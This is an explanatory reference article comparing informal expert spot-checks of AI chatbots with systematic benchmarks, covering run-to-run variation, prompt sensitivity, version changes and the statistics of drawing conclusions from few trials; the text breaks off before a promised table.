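# Judging AI reliability: informal expert spot-checks and systematic benchmarks

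## What counts as a spot-check, a benchmark and a reliable AI?

People usually use one of two methods to find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do some kind of work. A tax lawyer might type five questions from her recent files into a chatbot, find four of the answers good and one slightly off, and decide that the chatbot is adequate for first drafts. Nobody else sees her questions. A research group might instead write 500 tax questions with a marking scheme, put them all to the chatbot and its competitors, and publish the percentage that each system answers correctly.

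The lawyer did a spot-check, an informal test in which a person tries an AI on a few tasks of their own choosing and judges the results personally. Users often call this a "vibe check" or "vibe-testing". The research group built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a stated scoring rule, run the same way on every system. The 500-question test is invented, but real tax benchmarks exist. *SteuerLLM* (2026) introduces one of 115 questions from 18 German university examinations, with reference solutions and scoring schemes reviewed by tax law experts. *TaxPraBen* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark for Chinese tax practice.

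Four differences separate the two kinds of test.

- **Who picks the tasks.** The lawyer does, from whatever is on her desk. A benchmark's authors fix the list in advance, and it stays the same whatever a system does with the first few items.
- **How many there are.** Five, against hundreds.
- **Who grades, and by what rule.** The lawyer grades by her own sense of a good answer, and she can change that sense halfway through. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, put this at the centre of their definition of vibe-testing: the evaluator adapts both what goes into the model and the criteria for judging what comes out. On a benchmark the rule exists before the answers do.
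- **Whether a record allows repetition.** If the lawyer closes the browser tab, nobody can check her verdict, including the lawyer herself six months later. Anyone with a benchmark's questions and rule can run it again.

Even so, the benchmark isn't necessarily the better test of what the lawyer cares about. She can see at once whether an answer is fit to send to a client, which a marking scheme may ignore altogether. For example, *TaxPraBen* argues that an earlier tax benchmark overstated what the models could do in practice because it tested language understanding but neglected the structured output that tax work needs.

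### Between the two ends

All four differences are matters of degree. If the lawyer saves her five questions, writes down what a correct answer must contain, and asks every new chatbot the same five, she has a very small benchmark. A benchmark that relies on another AI model to mark essays for "helpfulness" somewhat resembles a spot-check.

Two common methods fall between spot-checks and benchmarks. In a crowd-voted comparison, visitors to a website ask their own questions, see two answers to each without being told which systems wrote them, and vote for one. The site then ranks the systems using the votes of many visitors. In blind expert grading, specialists mark answers against written criteria without knowing which system or person wrote them.

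| Method | Who picks the tasks | How many | Who grades, and how | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-check | The person testing | A handful | The same person, by feel | Usually none |
| Crowd-voted comparison | Each visitor | Few per visitor, very many in all | Each visitor, by preference | The site keeps the votes |
| Blind expert grading | An organiser, ideally by sampling real work | As many as the experts have time for | Experts, by written criteria | Tasks, answers and marks |
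| Benchmark | Its authors, in advance | Usually hundreds | A stated rule, often in software | Tasks, rule and scores |

Moving a test along this scale can change its result. Itzhak and colleagues took 200 problems from two programming benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them to suit imagined users, such as a beginner or a researcher. Other language models then compared pairs of answers from that user's point of view. In one pairing judged for the beginner, a model won 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalised ones. After a neutral rewrite it won 6%, so rewording alone does not explain the change. The judges were AI models and the users were fictional, which limits how far the result applies to real people. Still, the study shows that a fixed test and a personal one can rank the same two systems in opposite orders even when neither test contains a mistake.

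### Capability and reliability

Both spot-checks and benchmarks can confuse capability with reliability. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how dependably it does a task across repeated tries, varied wording and real conditions, and how bad its failures are. A system can be capable of a task but far from reliable at it.

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 tax questions many times. System A always answers the same 80 correctly and always fails the other 20, which might all concern foreign trusts. System B has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly every time. Both have the same failure rate (the share of tasks a system fails) of 20%. If a test includes each question only once, both will score about 80, so the score won't distinguish them.

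Running each of the 100 questions five times shows how the two systems differ. System A gets 80 questions right on all five tries. System B does so on only about 33, because it has an 80% chance of being right on each try and 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. But if a question counts as solved when at least one try succeeds, B solves practically all 100 and A still solves 80. B is therefore more capable, while A is more consistent, meaning that it is more likely to give the same outcome when someone runs the same task again.

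A is probably easier for the lawyer to use. Once she learns that it cannot do foreign trusts, she can keep those questions away from it and relax about the rest, whereas with B she has to check everything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of equally accurate models to argue that knowing a system's accuracy is not enough before deploying it, because targeted repairs and guardrails are possible when failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks but not when they are scattered.

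If B's errors are independent, though, asking it five times and taking the majority answer raises its success rate from 80% to about 94%, whereas asking A again won't help it with foreign trusts. This method is little use once a system has acted, for example by submitting a tax return.

Suppose the lawyer repeats her five questions the next morning. System A will earn exactly the same marks. System B has a 68% chance of getting the same mark twice on any one question (64% that both answers are right, plus 4% that both are wrong), so the chance that all five marks stay the same is only about 15%. She would usually see at least one mark change, and might reasonably doubt what her first test measured.

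Consistency is only one part of reliability. System A is perfectly consistent but wrong a fifth of the time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would be a poor one. They list three other parts of reliability: steadiness when conditions change, the ability to signal a likely failure, and limited damage when a failure occurs. The last matters to a tax practice because a clumsy sentence in a memo and a missed filing deadline can each count as one failed task, but only the missed deadline leads to a penalty.

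Current systems fall somewhere between A and B, and researchers can measure the gap between what these systems can do and what they do every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

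### Why one answer is weak evidence

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers, and so can one person who types it twice.

Developers can turn off the random draw by setting a value called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, but the output still varies. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, the engineer Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical. At the next token, 992 of the texts placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New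 York City". The texts differed because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the service is, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different total, which occasionally changes the choice between two nearly equal tokens. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

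A model can reach different conclusions when asked the same legal question more than once. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, condensed 500 American appeals cases on which the judges had split into five paragraphs each, and asked three leading models of 2024 which side should win. They put every question to each model 20 times at temperature zero. The share of questions on which a model named different winners ranged from 10.6% for Claude 3.5 to 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. The cases were deliberately hard and the models are now old, so these percentages don't describe current models. Another finding is still relevant. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only a different weighing of the arguments, so a lawyer who saw just one answer from a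 pair would have had no reason to doubt it.

Current AI products still vary from run to run. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, repeating each of 200 prompts 50 times per product and country. All the prompts called for a list. Two answers to the same prompt from the same product put a different item first 32% of the time. This figure measures agreement, not correctness, since several items may deserve first place. Prompts the researchers wrote themselves gave more consistent answers than those from existing collections, which is a reason for caution about any test whose questions come from the tester.

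Wording is a separate source of variation. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rephrased questions from four benchmarks without changing their meaning and put them to 13 models with random sampling turned off. Up to 23% of individual questions were marked differently after rephrasing, but average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points because answers that went from right to wrong largely cancelled out those that went from wrong to right. A benchmark's reported average therefore doesn't show these individual changes, though they can affect whether the lawyer sees a right or wrong answer to a particular question.

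The models in that study were mostly small or dated, and newer ones may be steadier. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens (here a made-up currency) and an even chance of winning 20 or nothing. They tested whether rewording the offer changed the sure amount at which a model switched from one option to the other. Most rewordings changed that amount very little for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but shifted it by close to one token for Claude Opus 5. Successive generations of OpenAI's models also grew steadier. But this is one short problem that can be solved with an easy calculation, and a question about a client's residence status has no such formula. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on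 a less tidy task, telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the sample pictures in the prompt changed, against 1.5% when nothing changed.

The lawyer's verdict also depends on which model was tested. "ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and the model inside it depends on the date and the subscription. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from October 2026 ordinary chats on the main paid plans ran on GPT-6 Sol, those on the free and cheapest plans on GPT-6 Luna, and the "Pro" reasoning option on GPT-6 Astra. The free plan's default had already changed in August, and that update mattered for legal questions like the lawyer's. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with the new free model, and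 68% less common with the new paid one, than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so the second figure could mean a fall from 30% to about 10% or from 3% to about 1%. In either case, a verdict from July was out of date by the autumn because the product had changed.

Even a model's name doesn't reliably identify the system being tested. After the August update, GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chat was a different version from the GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on a fixed set of rule-application problems in March 2026 and 98.5% in April, under the same name and with no announced change. The paper promotes a competing rule-based product, which could bias it towards showing that language models are changeable, though an unexplained improvement seems an unlikely result to invent.

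How someone accesses an AI also makes a difference. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version, and he thought few users realised this (Willison, 2026). The Decoder reported that month that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saw two groups talking past each other. Some people judged AI by outdated models, while others used the newest ones inside tools such as Codex and Claude Code, which let a model run programs and work through a long task. Such tools affect reliability as well as capability. For example, a chatbot that can look up the current tax code may correctly answer a question that the same model gets wrong from memory.

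So the lawyer's five answers are a small sample from a chatbot whose behavior changes. But she knows tax law and chose questions that matter to her practice, and if the chatbot were hopeless, she would probably have found out by the second question. When can an expert correctly judge an AI's reliability from a few trials, and when do those trials mislead?

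## How do professionals test an AI informally?

The best evidence on how people test an AI informally comes from software workers and AI enthusiasts, and most of it is what they told researchers rather than what researchers saw them do.

Itzhak and colleagues give the fullest account. Besides running their experiment with rewritten programming problems, they surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through posts on sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly half were AI experts, and nearly half had another technical background. All used AI tools at least several times a week. When the researchers asked whether they had ever vibe-tested a model, 82% said yes and 14% weren't sure. But a survey titled "Vibe-Testing AI Systems" will mostly attract people who do it, so the 82% can't be used as an estimate for professionals in general.

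The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube videos, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one task and judge the result in words. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they chose by vibe-testing, to extract the individual tests, then corrected them by hand. Because they selected the comparisons for variety, the collection shows what kinds of test people run but not how common each kind is.

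### From a task to a verdict

In the survey, 73% of respondents said they typically spot-check an AI with tasks from their own work. Some also keep test prompts, with 39% using a small personal set and 18% having one favourite that they always use to judge a new model. But 51% improvise, and only 10% have a consistent set. People who improvise ask each new model different questions, so the questions alone may explain why one model seems better than another.

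Testers then write the prompt, and Itzhak and colleagues found seven ways in which they shape it. They choose the type of task, its difficulty, whether to place it in a real setting or leave it abstract, who the answer is for, how much to leave unsaid, how strict the rules are, and whether to supply material such as a document or make the model work from memory. For example, one test from the technology site Tom's Guide asked for an explanation in terms of cooking, for readers without a technical background. About 45% of the survey's respondents deliberately give vague instructions to see how a model handles them.

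Then the tester reads the answer. Nearly all respondents (92%) care about correctness, 59% about clarity and 41% about how well the answer fits into their work. An expert can often judge correctness from memory, but other people have to look things up. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), members of the public described searching Google to see whether reputable sources agreed, or opening the links in an answer when something important depended on it. Long answers make careful reading less likely. Itzhak and colleagues asked six graduate students to compare pairs of programming answers, and several admitted skimming parts of the longest ones and relying on rules of thumb.

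In the survey, 65% of testers also compare the outputs of different models side by side. Only 39% usually run the same prompt again, although a second run is the simplest way to check whether the first answer was typical.

The step from these impressions to a verdict is the least documented. The survey had no question about how many tasks a person tries before deciding or how often the decision turned out to be right.

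### What users say benchmarks miss

Of the roughly 44 people who answered the question, 86% had at some point met a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it looks, because one such model is enough for a yes and most of these people use AI every day. Their answers were milder when they rated, on a seven-point scale, how closely their impressions match published results. Half chose 5 or 6, fewer than a quarter chose 2 or 3, and nobody chose 1 or 7.

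The survey also asked which qualities people judge answers by and which ones benchmarks fail to measure well. Respondents could tick several.

| Quality | Judge answers by it | Say benchmarks measure it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 92% | no figure |
| Clarity | 59% | 27% |
| Fit with own work | 41% | 61% |
| Tone and style | 33% | 41% |
| Stability across tries | 20% | 32% |
| Handling of ambiguity | 18% | 34% |
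| Trustworthiness and safety | no figure | 27% |

The most common complaint is that benchmarks poorly measure how well an AI fits one's own work. No single fixed test could fully address this, because people's work differs. Benchmarks can test stability, however, since anyone who runs one can run it five times.

The researchers may have nudged respondents towards some of these answers. They introduced the survey as being about interaction patterns that standard benchmarks don't capture, and listed usefulness for one's workflow, clarity, tone and the handling of ambiguity as things a vibe-tester might notice. All four were then among the answer options.

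### How the user can change the winner

Itzhak and colleagues used the survey and the 40 reports to define vibe-testing as adapting both the task and the criteria. Their experiment with rewritten problems shows how much each can matter.

The four imagined users ranged from a beginner on a statistics course to an advanced developer who wanted concise answers. One problem was to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. In the beginner's version, the user also asked for a plain explanation before each block of code and a few small experiments to try. In the developer's version, the user asked for only the finished code and a very brief note. The neutral rewrites added nothing about the user.

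Two models then answered every version. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, that answer won. Otherwise, AI judges decided which answer suited the user better on seven qualities, including clarity and fit with the user's work. They judged each pair in both orders, in case they favoured the answer that came first. The table shows the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, on 100 problems.

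| Imagined user | Original problem | Neutral rewrite | Personalised problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The original problems are the same for all four users, so the differences within that column come from the criteria alone. GPT-5.1 almost always lost when judged for the beginner and almost always won when judged for the developer. This seems to be because GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor. Once the beginner's prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 supplied them and won most of the comparisons.

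Prompt length doesn't fully explain the effect. When the researchers added only one to three words, such as "simple" for the beginner, GPT-5.1's share still rose from 3% to 16%. The size of the effect depends heavily on the models being compared. GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose from 9% to 94% against the older GPT-4o, but in a comparison between two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3, the beginner's share stayed at 54%.

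These reversals are weak evidence about failure rates. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B each produced working code about 94% of the time, so the judges were mostly choosing between two correct answers. A beginner who prefers one model has learned which one suits her, but she could easily mistake that for evidence that it is more reliable.

The weakest part of the experiment is the judging. On the original problems, the six graduate students agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time and with each other 94% of the time. On the personalised problems, where the reversals happened, they agreed with the AI judges only 50% of the time and with each other 40%. The researchers call that part of the check inconclusive because it covered few problems and the answers were long. Two of the three AI judges were also the models being compared. Counting only the third judge's votes, the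 beginner's 77% fell to 72%, but the developer's 58% fell to 40%, which would make the other model the winner. The experiment also covered only short programming tasks with no follow-up questions, whereas a real tester can usually reply.

### Inside product teams

People who build products on language models test informally as part of their job. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 of them between February and May 2025, in fields including healthcare, law and education. Twelve said they start with vibe checks, and one called these checks "irreplaceable".

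Professionals used informal tests for several purposes. One data scientist showed colleagues an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors and think about safeguards. Another, who worked on tools for law enforcement, tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for in the answers. He then generated a larger batch of answers with different models and settings and gave it to users to rate. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and kept the results in a huge spreadsheet, where she scored each line out of ten for whether it would sound right aloud. She still described the result as "based on vibes". Recording and scoring the lines makes her method somewhat like a benchmark, but the scores depend on her own judgment of how each line sounds.

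Fifteen of the 19 also relied on outside judgement from specialists, and repeatedly consulted the same sort of people. van der Maden and colleagues call these experts "living benchmarks" because teams use them as a constant reference for judging whether a product is improving. At one retailer, interior designers gave interviews, then commented on the product in workshops, and later scored its accuracy on a platform that an intern had built. Experts are a less constant reference than a list of questions, however, because by the tenth version of a product they may have grown used to its quirks or stricter about them.

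Experts and developers can also be wrong about what counts as a failure. A researcher working on voice systems for cars described test sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers saw a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had done just what he wanted.

The most common difficulty, which 17 of the 19 reported, was knowing what to do with the results. A young Black woman who tried one training chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted this, but couldn't tell from her complaint whether to change the instructions, the length of the answers or the way the conversation ran. Scores were often just as hard to act on. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how far the documents it retrieved support its answers. The best reply she got was that they would monitor trends,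 and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. This is partly because a low score can come from the model, the prompt, the document search, or some combination of these. The problem therefore affects spot-checks and formal scores equally.

Large companies with plenty of engineers have similar habits. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and surveyed many more. Among respondents who worked with language models, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation, 46.5% said that teams chose their measures ad hoc, and 36.3% reported missing or inconsistent evaluation. (van der Maden and colleagues misquote two of these figures, writing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms.) The survey went to nearly 13,000 people, but only 182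 responses reached the part on language models, so people with strong feelings about testing may be over-represented. About half of the respondents had also tried using a language model to grade answers, and 30% had tried scheduled automatic tests.

### Scientists and doctors

There is much less evidence from other professions. Skogvoll and Odden (2025), in *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools*, interviewed 12 professors at one Scandinavian university in 2024. One of the 19 practices they identified was testing an AI on one's own subject, often out of curiosity or to find out what students would get if they asked it about the course. One professor thought ChatGPT would almost always be right about calculus because the subject is so "well-trodden". This judgment about a whole field seems to rest at least partly on an assumption about the model's training data, not only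 on how many answers it got right.

The available studies of doctors touch on only single steps of an informal test. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* gave American physicians three written cases to work through with GPT-4 and classified how they presented the cases to the chatbot. This sheds light on how doctors write prompts, but not on how they choose cases, an important part of a spot-check, because the researchers supplied them. In *Perceptions of large language models in medical education and clinical practice*, a survey of paediatric emergency physicians in Saudi Arabia, 60% agreed that ChatGPT's medical answers were generally accurate. They may have formed that opinion through their own trials, from colleagues or from the news.

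Lawyers and doctors may not test an AI the way programmers do. A programmer can run the code and see within seconds whether it works, but a tax lawyer may not learn for a year that a piece of advice was wrong.

### A necessity or a stage to outgrow?

van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal testing is a necessary adaptation to language models, which researchers should support instead of trying to replace. They give four reasons. Developers build models for general use, so a good published score guarantees little about one company's narrow task; one interviewee called the standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose. There is often no answer key either, because outputs vary from run to run and users legitimately disagree about quality. The familiar measures have also stopped telling engineers what to repair. Finally, new evaluation tools take longer to learn than busy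 teams think they are worth.

Nahar and colleagues treat manual testing more as a burden, describing it as slow and inefficient. They report that some teams skipped automation to move quickly, and that this caused them problems later. With manual testing, someone has to repeat all the checks whenever a team switches to a new model or edits its prompt. Many of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed seem to want to move beyond informal testing. Eleven described attempts to turn their ad hoc checks into something reusable, and one dismissed his team's current practice as "not at all scientific".

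Having narrow tasks is a good reason for a team to test on its own tasks, but it can do that with 200 saved examples as well as with five improvised ones. Variation between runs is a reason against informal testing, because a few tries reveal less about a system the less predictable it is. Learning new tools does take effort, but it could get easier. The remaining argument for informal testing is that it is difficult to know in advance what a good or bad answer looks like. Nobody can write a marking scheme for a patronising tone before someone has noticed that the chatbot is patronising, and a person who tries the product seems hard to replace for noticing such problems.

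Neither group measured whether informal verdicts are accurate. Van der Maden and colleagues relied on what people said about their own work, and they acknowledge that their background in human-computer interaction influenced how they framed the problem. Nahar and colleagues recorded which methods people used and liked, but didn't test how well those methods work. "Irreplaceable" therefore describes how useful vibe checks feel to someone who depends on them. The data scientist with the law enforcement tools had perhaps the most sensible approach, because he used his first impressions to decide what to look for and then collected a larger set of answers for other people to judge.

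## How much can a few trials show?

Suppose the tax lawyer asks a chatbot ten questions and finds nothing wrong with the answers. How often might it still fail in her practice? Her expertise helps her judge the answers, but she still has only ten trials. The simplest calculation assumes that her questions are a random sample of her work, that the outcomes are independent, and that she notices every failure. None of these assumptions fully holds in practice, and her choice of questions can bias the result in either direction.

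### What a clean run rules out

If the chatbot fails on a share f of tasks, it succeeds on any one task with probability 1 − f. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. A chatbot that gets 5% of questions wrong will therefore make no mistakes in about 60% of ten-question tests, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The lawyer has the opposite problem. She knows the result and wants the failure rate. Statisticians usually find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time and treat any higher rate as ruled out. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten clean trials, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so the limit is about 26%.

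| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut: 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So the lawyer needs 59 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%. The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns software that detects AI-written text. To show that such software wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand human-written documents, an auditor would have to run it on 2,995 of them without a false alarm.

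The shortcut in the last column is the "rule of three". It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f when f is small, so n times f comes to about 3. Medical writers often credit the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who discussed it in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" However, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, dates its first discussion in medicine to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. The rule gives too high a figure for very short tests. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggested 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which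 gives 25.6% for ten trials, very close to the exact figure.

The 26% is an upper limit with 95% confidence, which means that someone who applies this method to many tests will set the limit too low in at most 5% of them. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, and it doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. The guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. Suppose the lawyer blames each bad answer on her own wording and restarts the count until she gets ten good answers in a row. A chatbot that fails 20% of the time will eventually pass this test, after about 42 questions on average.

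The limit also covers only the failures she notices. If she catches four out of five failures and finds none in ten answers, the limit is 32%.

### Conclusions that need little evidence

One correct answer shows that a system can do a task, unless it got there by luck. A random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time. If a system gets even one answer wrong, the claim that it never fails is false.

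Frequent faults show up quickly too. A fault that affects half of all answers has a 97% chance of appearing within five trials, and one that affects 30% has a 97% chance of appearing within ten. If a chatbot routinely invents case citations, the lawyer will almost certainly find out on the first afternoon. But a single failure is poor evidence of a high failure rate. A system that fails only 5% of the time has a 23% chance of failing at least once in five trials, so she could easily reject a good chatbot after one unlucky question.

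When failures are rare, a bad result is much more informative than a good one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how far the results of a 520-prompt safety test should shift the odds between a given rate of harmful answers and half that rate. If the given rate is 1%, finding no harmful answers is strong evidence for the lower rate, making the higher one about 14 times less likely relative to it. If the given rate is one in 10,000, finding none shifts the odds by less than 3%, whereas finding one nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. These figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent, and a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers can learn more from each try than from a prompt on a fixed list.

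### What the tester already believed

Two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same ten answers with no failures if they started with different beliefs. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a beta distribution, a curve over possible failure rates that depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. The belief is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures and *b* successes, and its average failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Updating it means adding the new failures to *a* and the new successes to *b*.

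Suppose one lawyer considers every failure rate equally likely, which corresponds to one imagined failure and one imagined success. A hopeful colleague starts from one imagined failure in 20 answers, and a sceptical one from four in 20. All three then see ten clean answers, which adds ten to each lawyer's b.

| Lawyer | Expected failure rate before | Expected rate after | 95% chance that the rate is below |
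|---|---|---|---|
| No idea | 50% | 8% | 24% |
| Hopeful | 5% | 3% | 10% |
| Sceptical | 20% | 13% | 25% |

The hopeful lawyer and the sceptic still disagree by a factor of four, as they did at the start. With only ten trials, their conclusions depend heavily on their prior beliefs.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that people should use what they know instead of pretending to know nothing. Treating every failure rate as equally likely means giving even odds that the rate is above 50%, which is absurd for most medical risks. In their main example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior belief centred on that rate lowers the limit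 to 0.11%.

They also warn against using the upper limit in further calculations, where a cautious figure can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false alarms. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%, while using their best estimate of the rate put it at about 5%.

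Their advice is harder to follow for AI than for contrast agents. The natural starting point for judging a new chatbot is the previous version's record, but an update can change performance a great deal, and a person's sense of which questions should be easy may not apply to a machine.

### Why ten similar questions are worth fewer than ten

Suppose all ten of the lawyer's questions concern the same capital gains relief. If the chatbot has learned how the relief works, it will probably get them all right; otherwise it may get most of them wrong. Because the outcomes are correlated, each extra question provides less evidence about the chatbot's reliability than a question on an unrelated topic would.

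Trials with correlated outcomes provide less information than the same number of independent trials. According to a formula from survey research, if the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), n trials are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation barely helps, since even a thousand are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

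Correlation also makes runs without failures more common. Suppose failure rates vary across topics according to a beta distribution, with an average of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 within topics. The chance of seeing no failures is then 11% for ten unrelated questions but 54% for ten questions on one topic.

The size of the correlation depends on what the tasks share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two benchmarks. The first used school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. For one small model, the correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so ten of them give about as much information as 1.3 independent problems. When Qiu drew 100 problems from ten templates instead of 100 templates, the standard deviation of the model's score (its typical distance from the average over repeated draws)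 rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The second was the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real repair tasks from 12 software projects. In the published results of 129 AI systems, the typical correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04, so ten of them give about as much information as seven and a half independent tasks.

Ten questions on one tax relief are probably more alike than ten bugs in one project and less alike than ten copies of a template. The lawyer can't work out the correlation from her ten answers because she has none from other topics to compare them with. Qiu had the same problem when all 40 tasks in a test came from one project. Error bars calculated by resampling whole projects within that test almost never contained the system's true score. Error bars based on earlier systems' results on a wider range of tasks were much better.

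### Repeating a task or adding a new one

Asking the same question ten times is the extreme case of using similar prompts. It measures how consistent a system is on that question, but the lawyer needs different questions to learn how often the system fails across her work. Systems A and B from the start of this reference both fail 20% of the time, A always on the same questions and B at random. If she picks one question at random and asks it ten times, System A has an 80% chance of answering correctly every time, and she might well conclude that it never fails. System B has only an 11% chance. With ten different questions, either system has only about an 11% chance of a perfect score.

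On programming and similar tasks, current models behave more like System A. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bar around a typical model's score by only 14%. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark for operating particle physics software, ten models had the same pass or fail result on all five runs in 82.5% of cases.

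Agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, can vary more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that an open programming model solved 34% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on a typical single run. The model solved 53% of the tasks at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% all five times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that chance differences between runs accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results on the hardest questions of GAIA, a test of web research and tool use. The figure was about 37% for the newer GPT-5.

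Even for an erratic agent, a tester with a fixed number of runs can estimate the overall failure rate more precisely by trying new tasks than by repeating old ones. Mustahsan and colleagues split the uncertainty in a score into two parts. The part due to differences between tasks shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. The part due to chance variation between runs depends on the total number of runs, however they are divided among tasks. In their example, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error (the likely size of the sampling error) 68% smaller than running ten tasks 40 times each. The calculation leaves out the work of writing and checking a new task, which for a lawyer may be much greater than the work of rerunning an old one.

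### One hundred answers to every question

The Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) shows what a single trial can miss. The researchers used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level biology, physics and chemistry. They asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini each question 100 times in each of four wordings, with the temperature set to zero, for a total of 158,400 answers. One prompt specified an answer format, one left that out, one began with "Please" and one with "I order you".

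With so many answers, the researchers used three standards for what counts as getting a question right. The table shows roughly how many questions each model passed with the formatted prompt.

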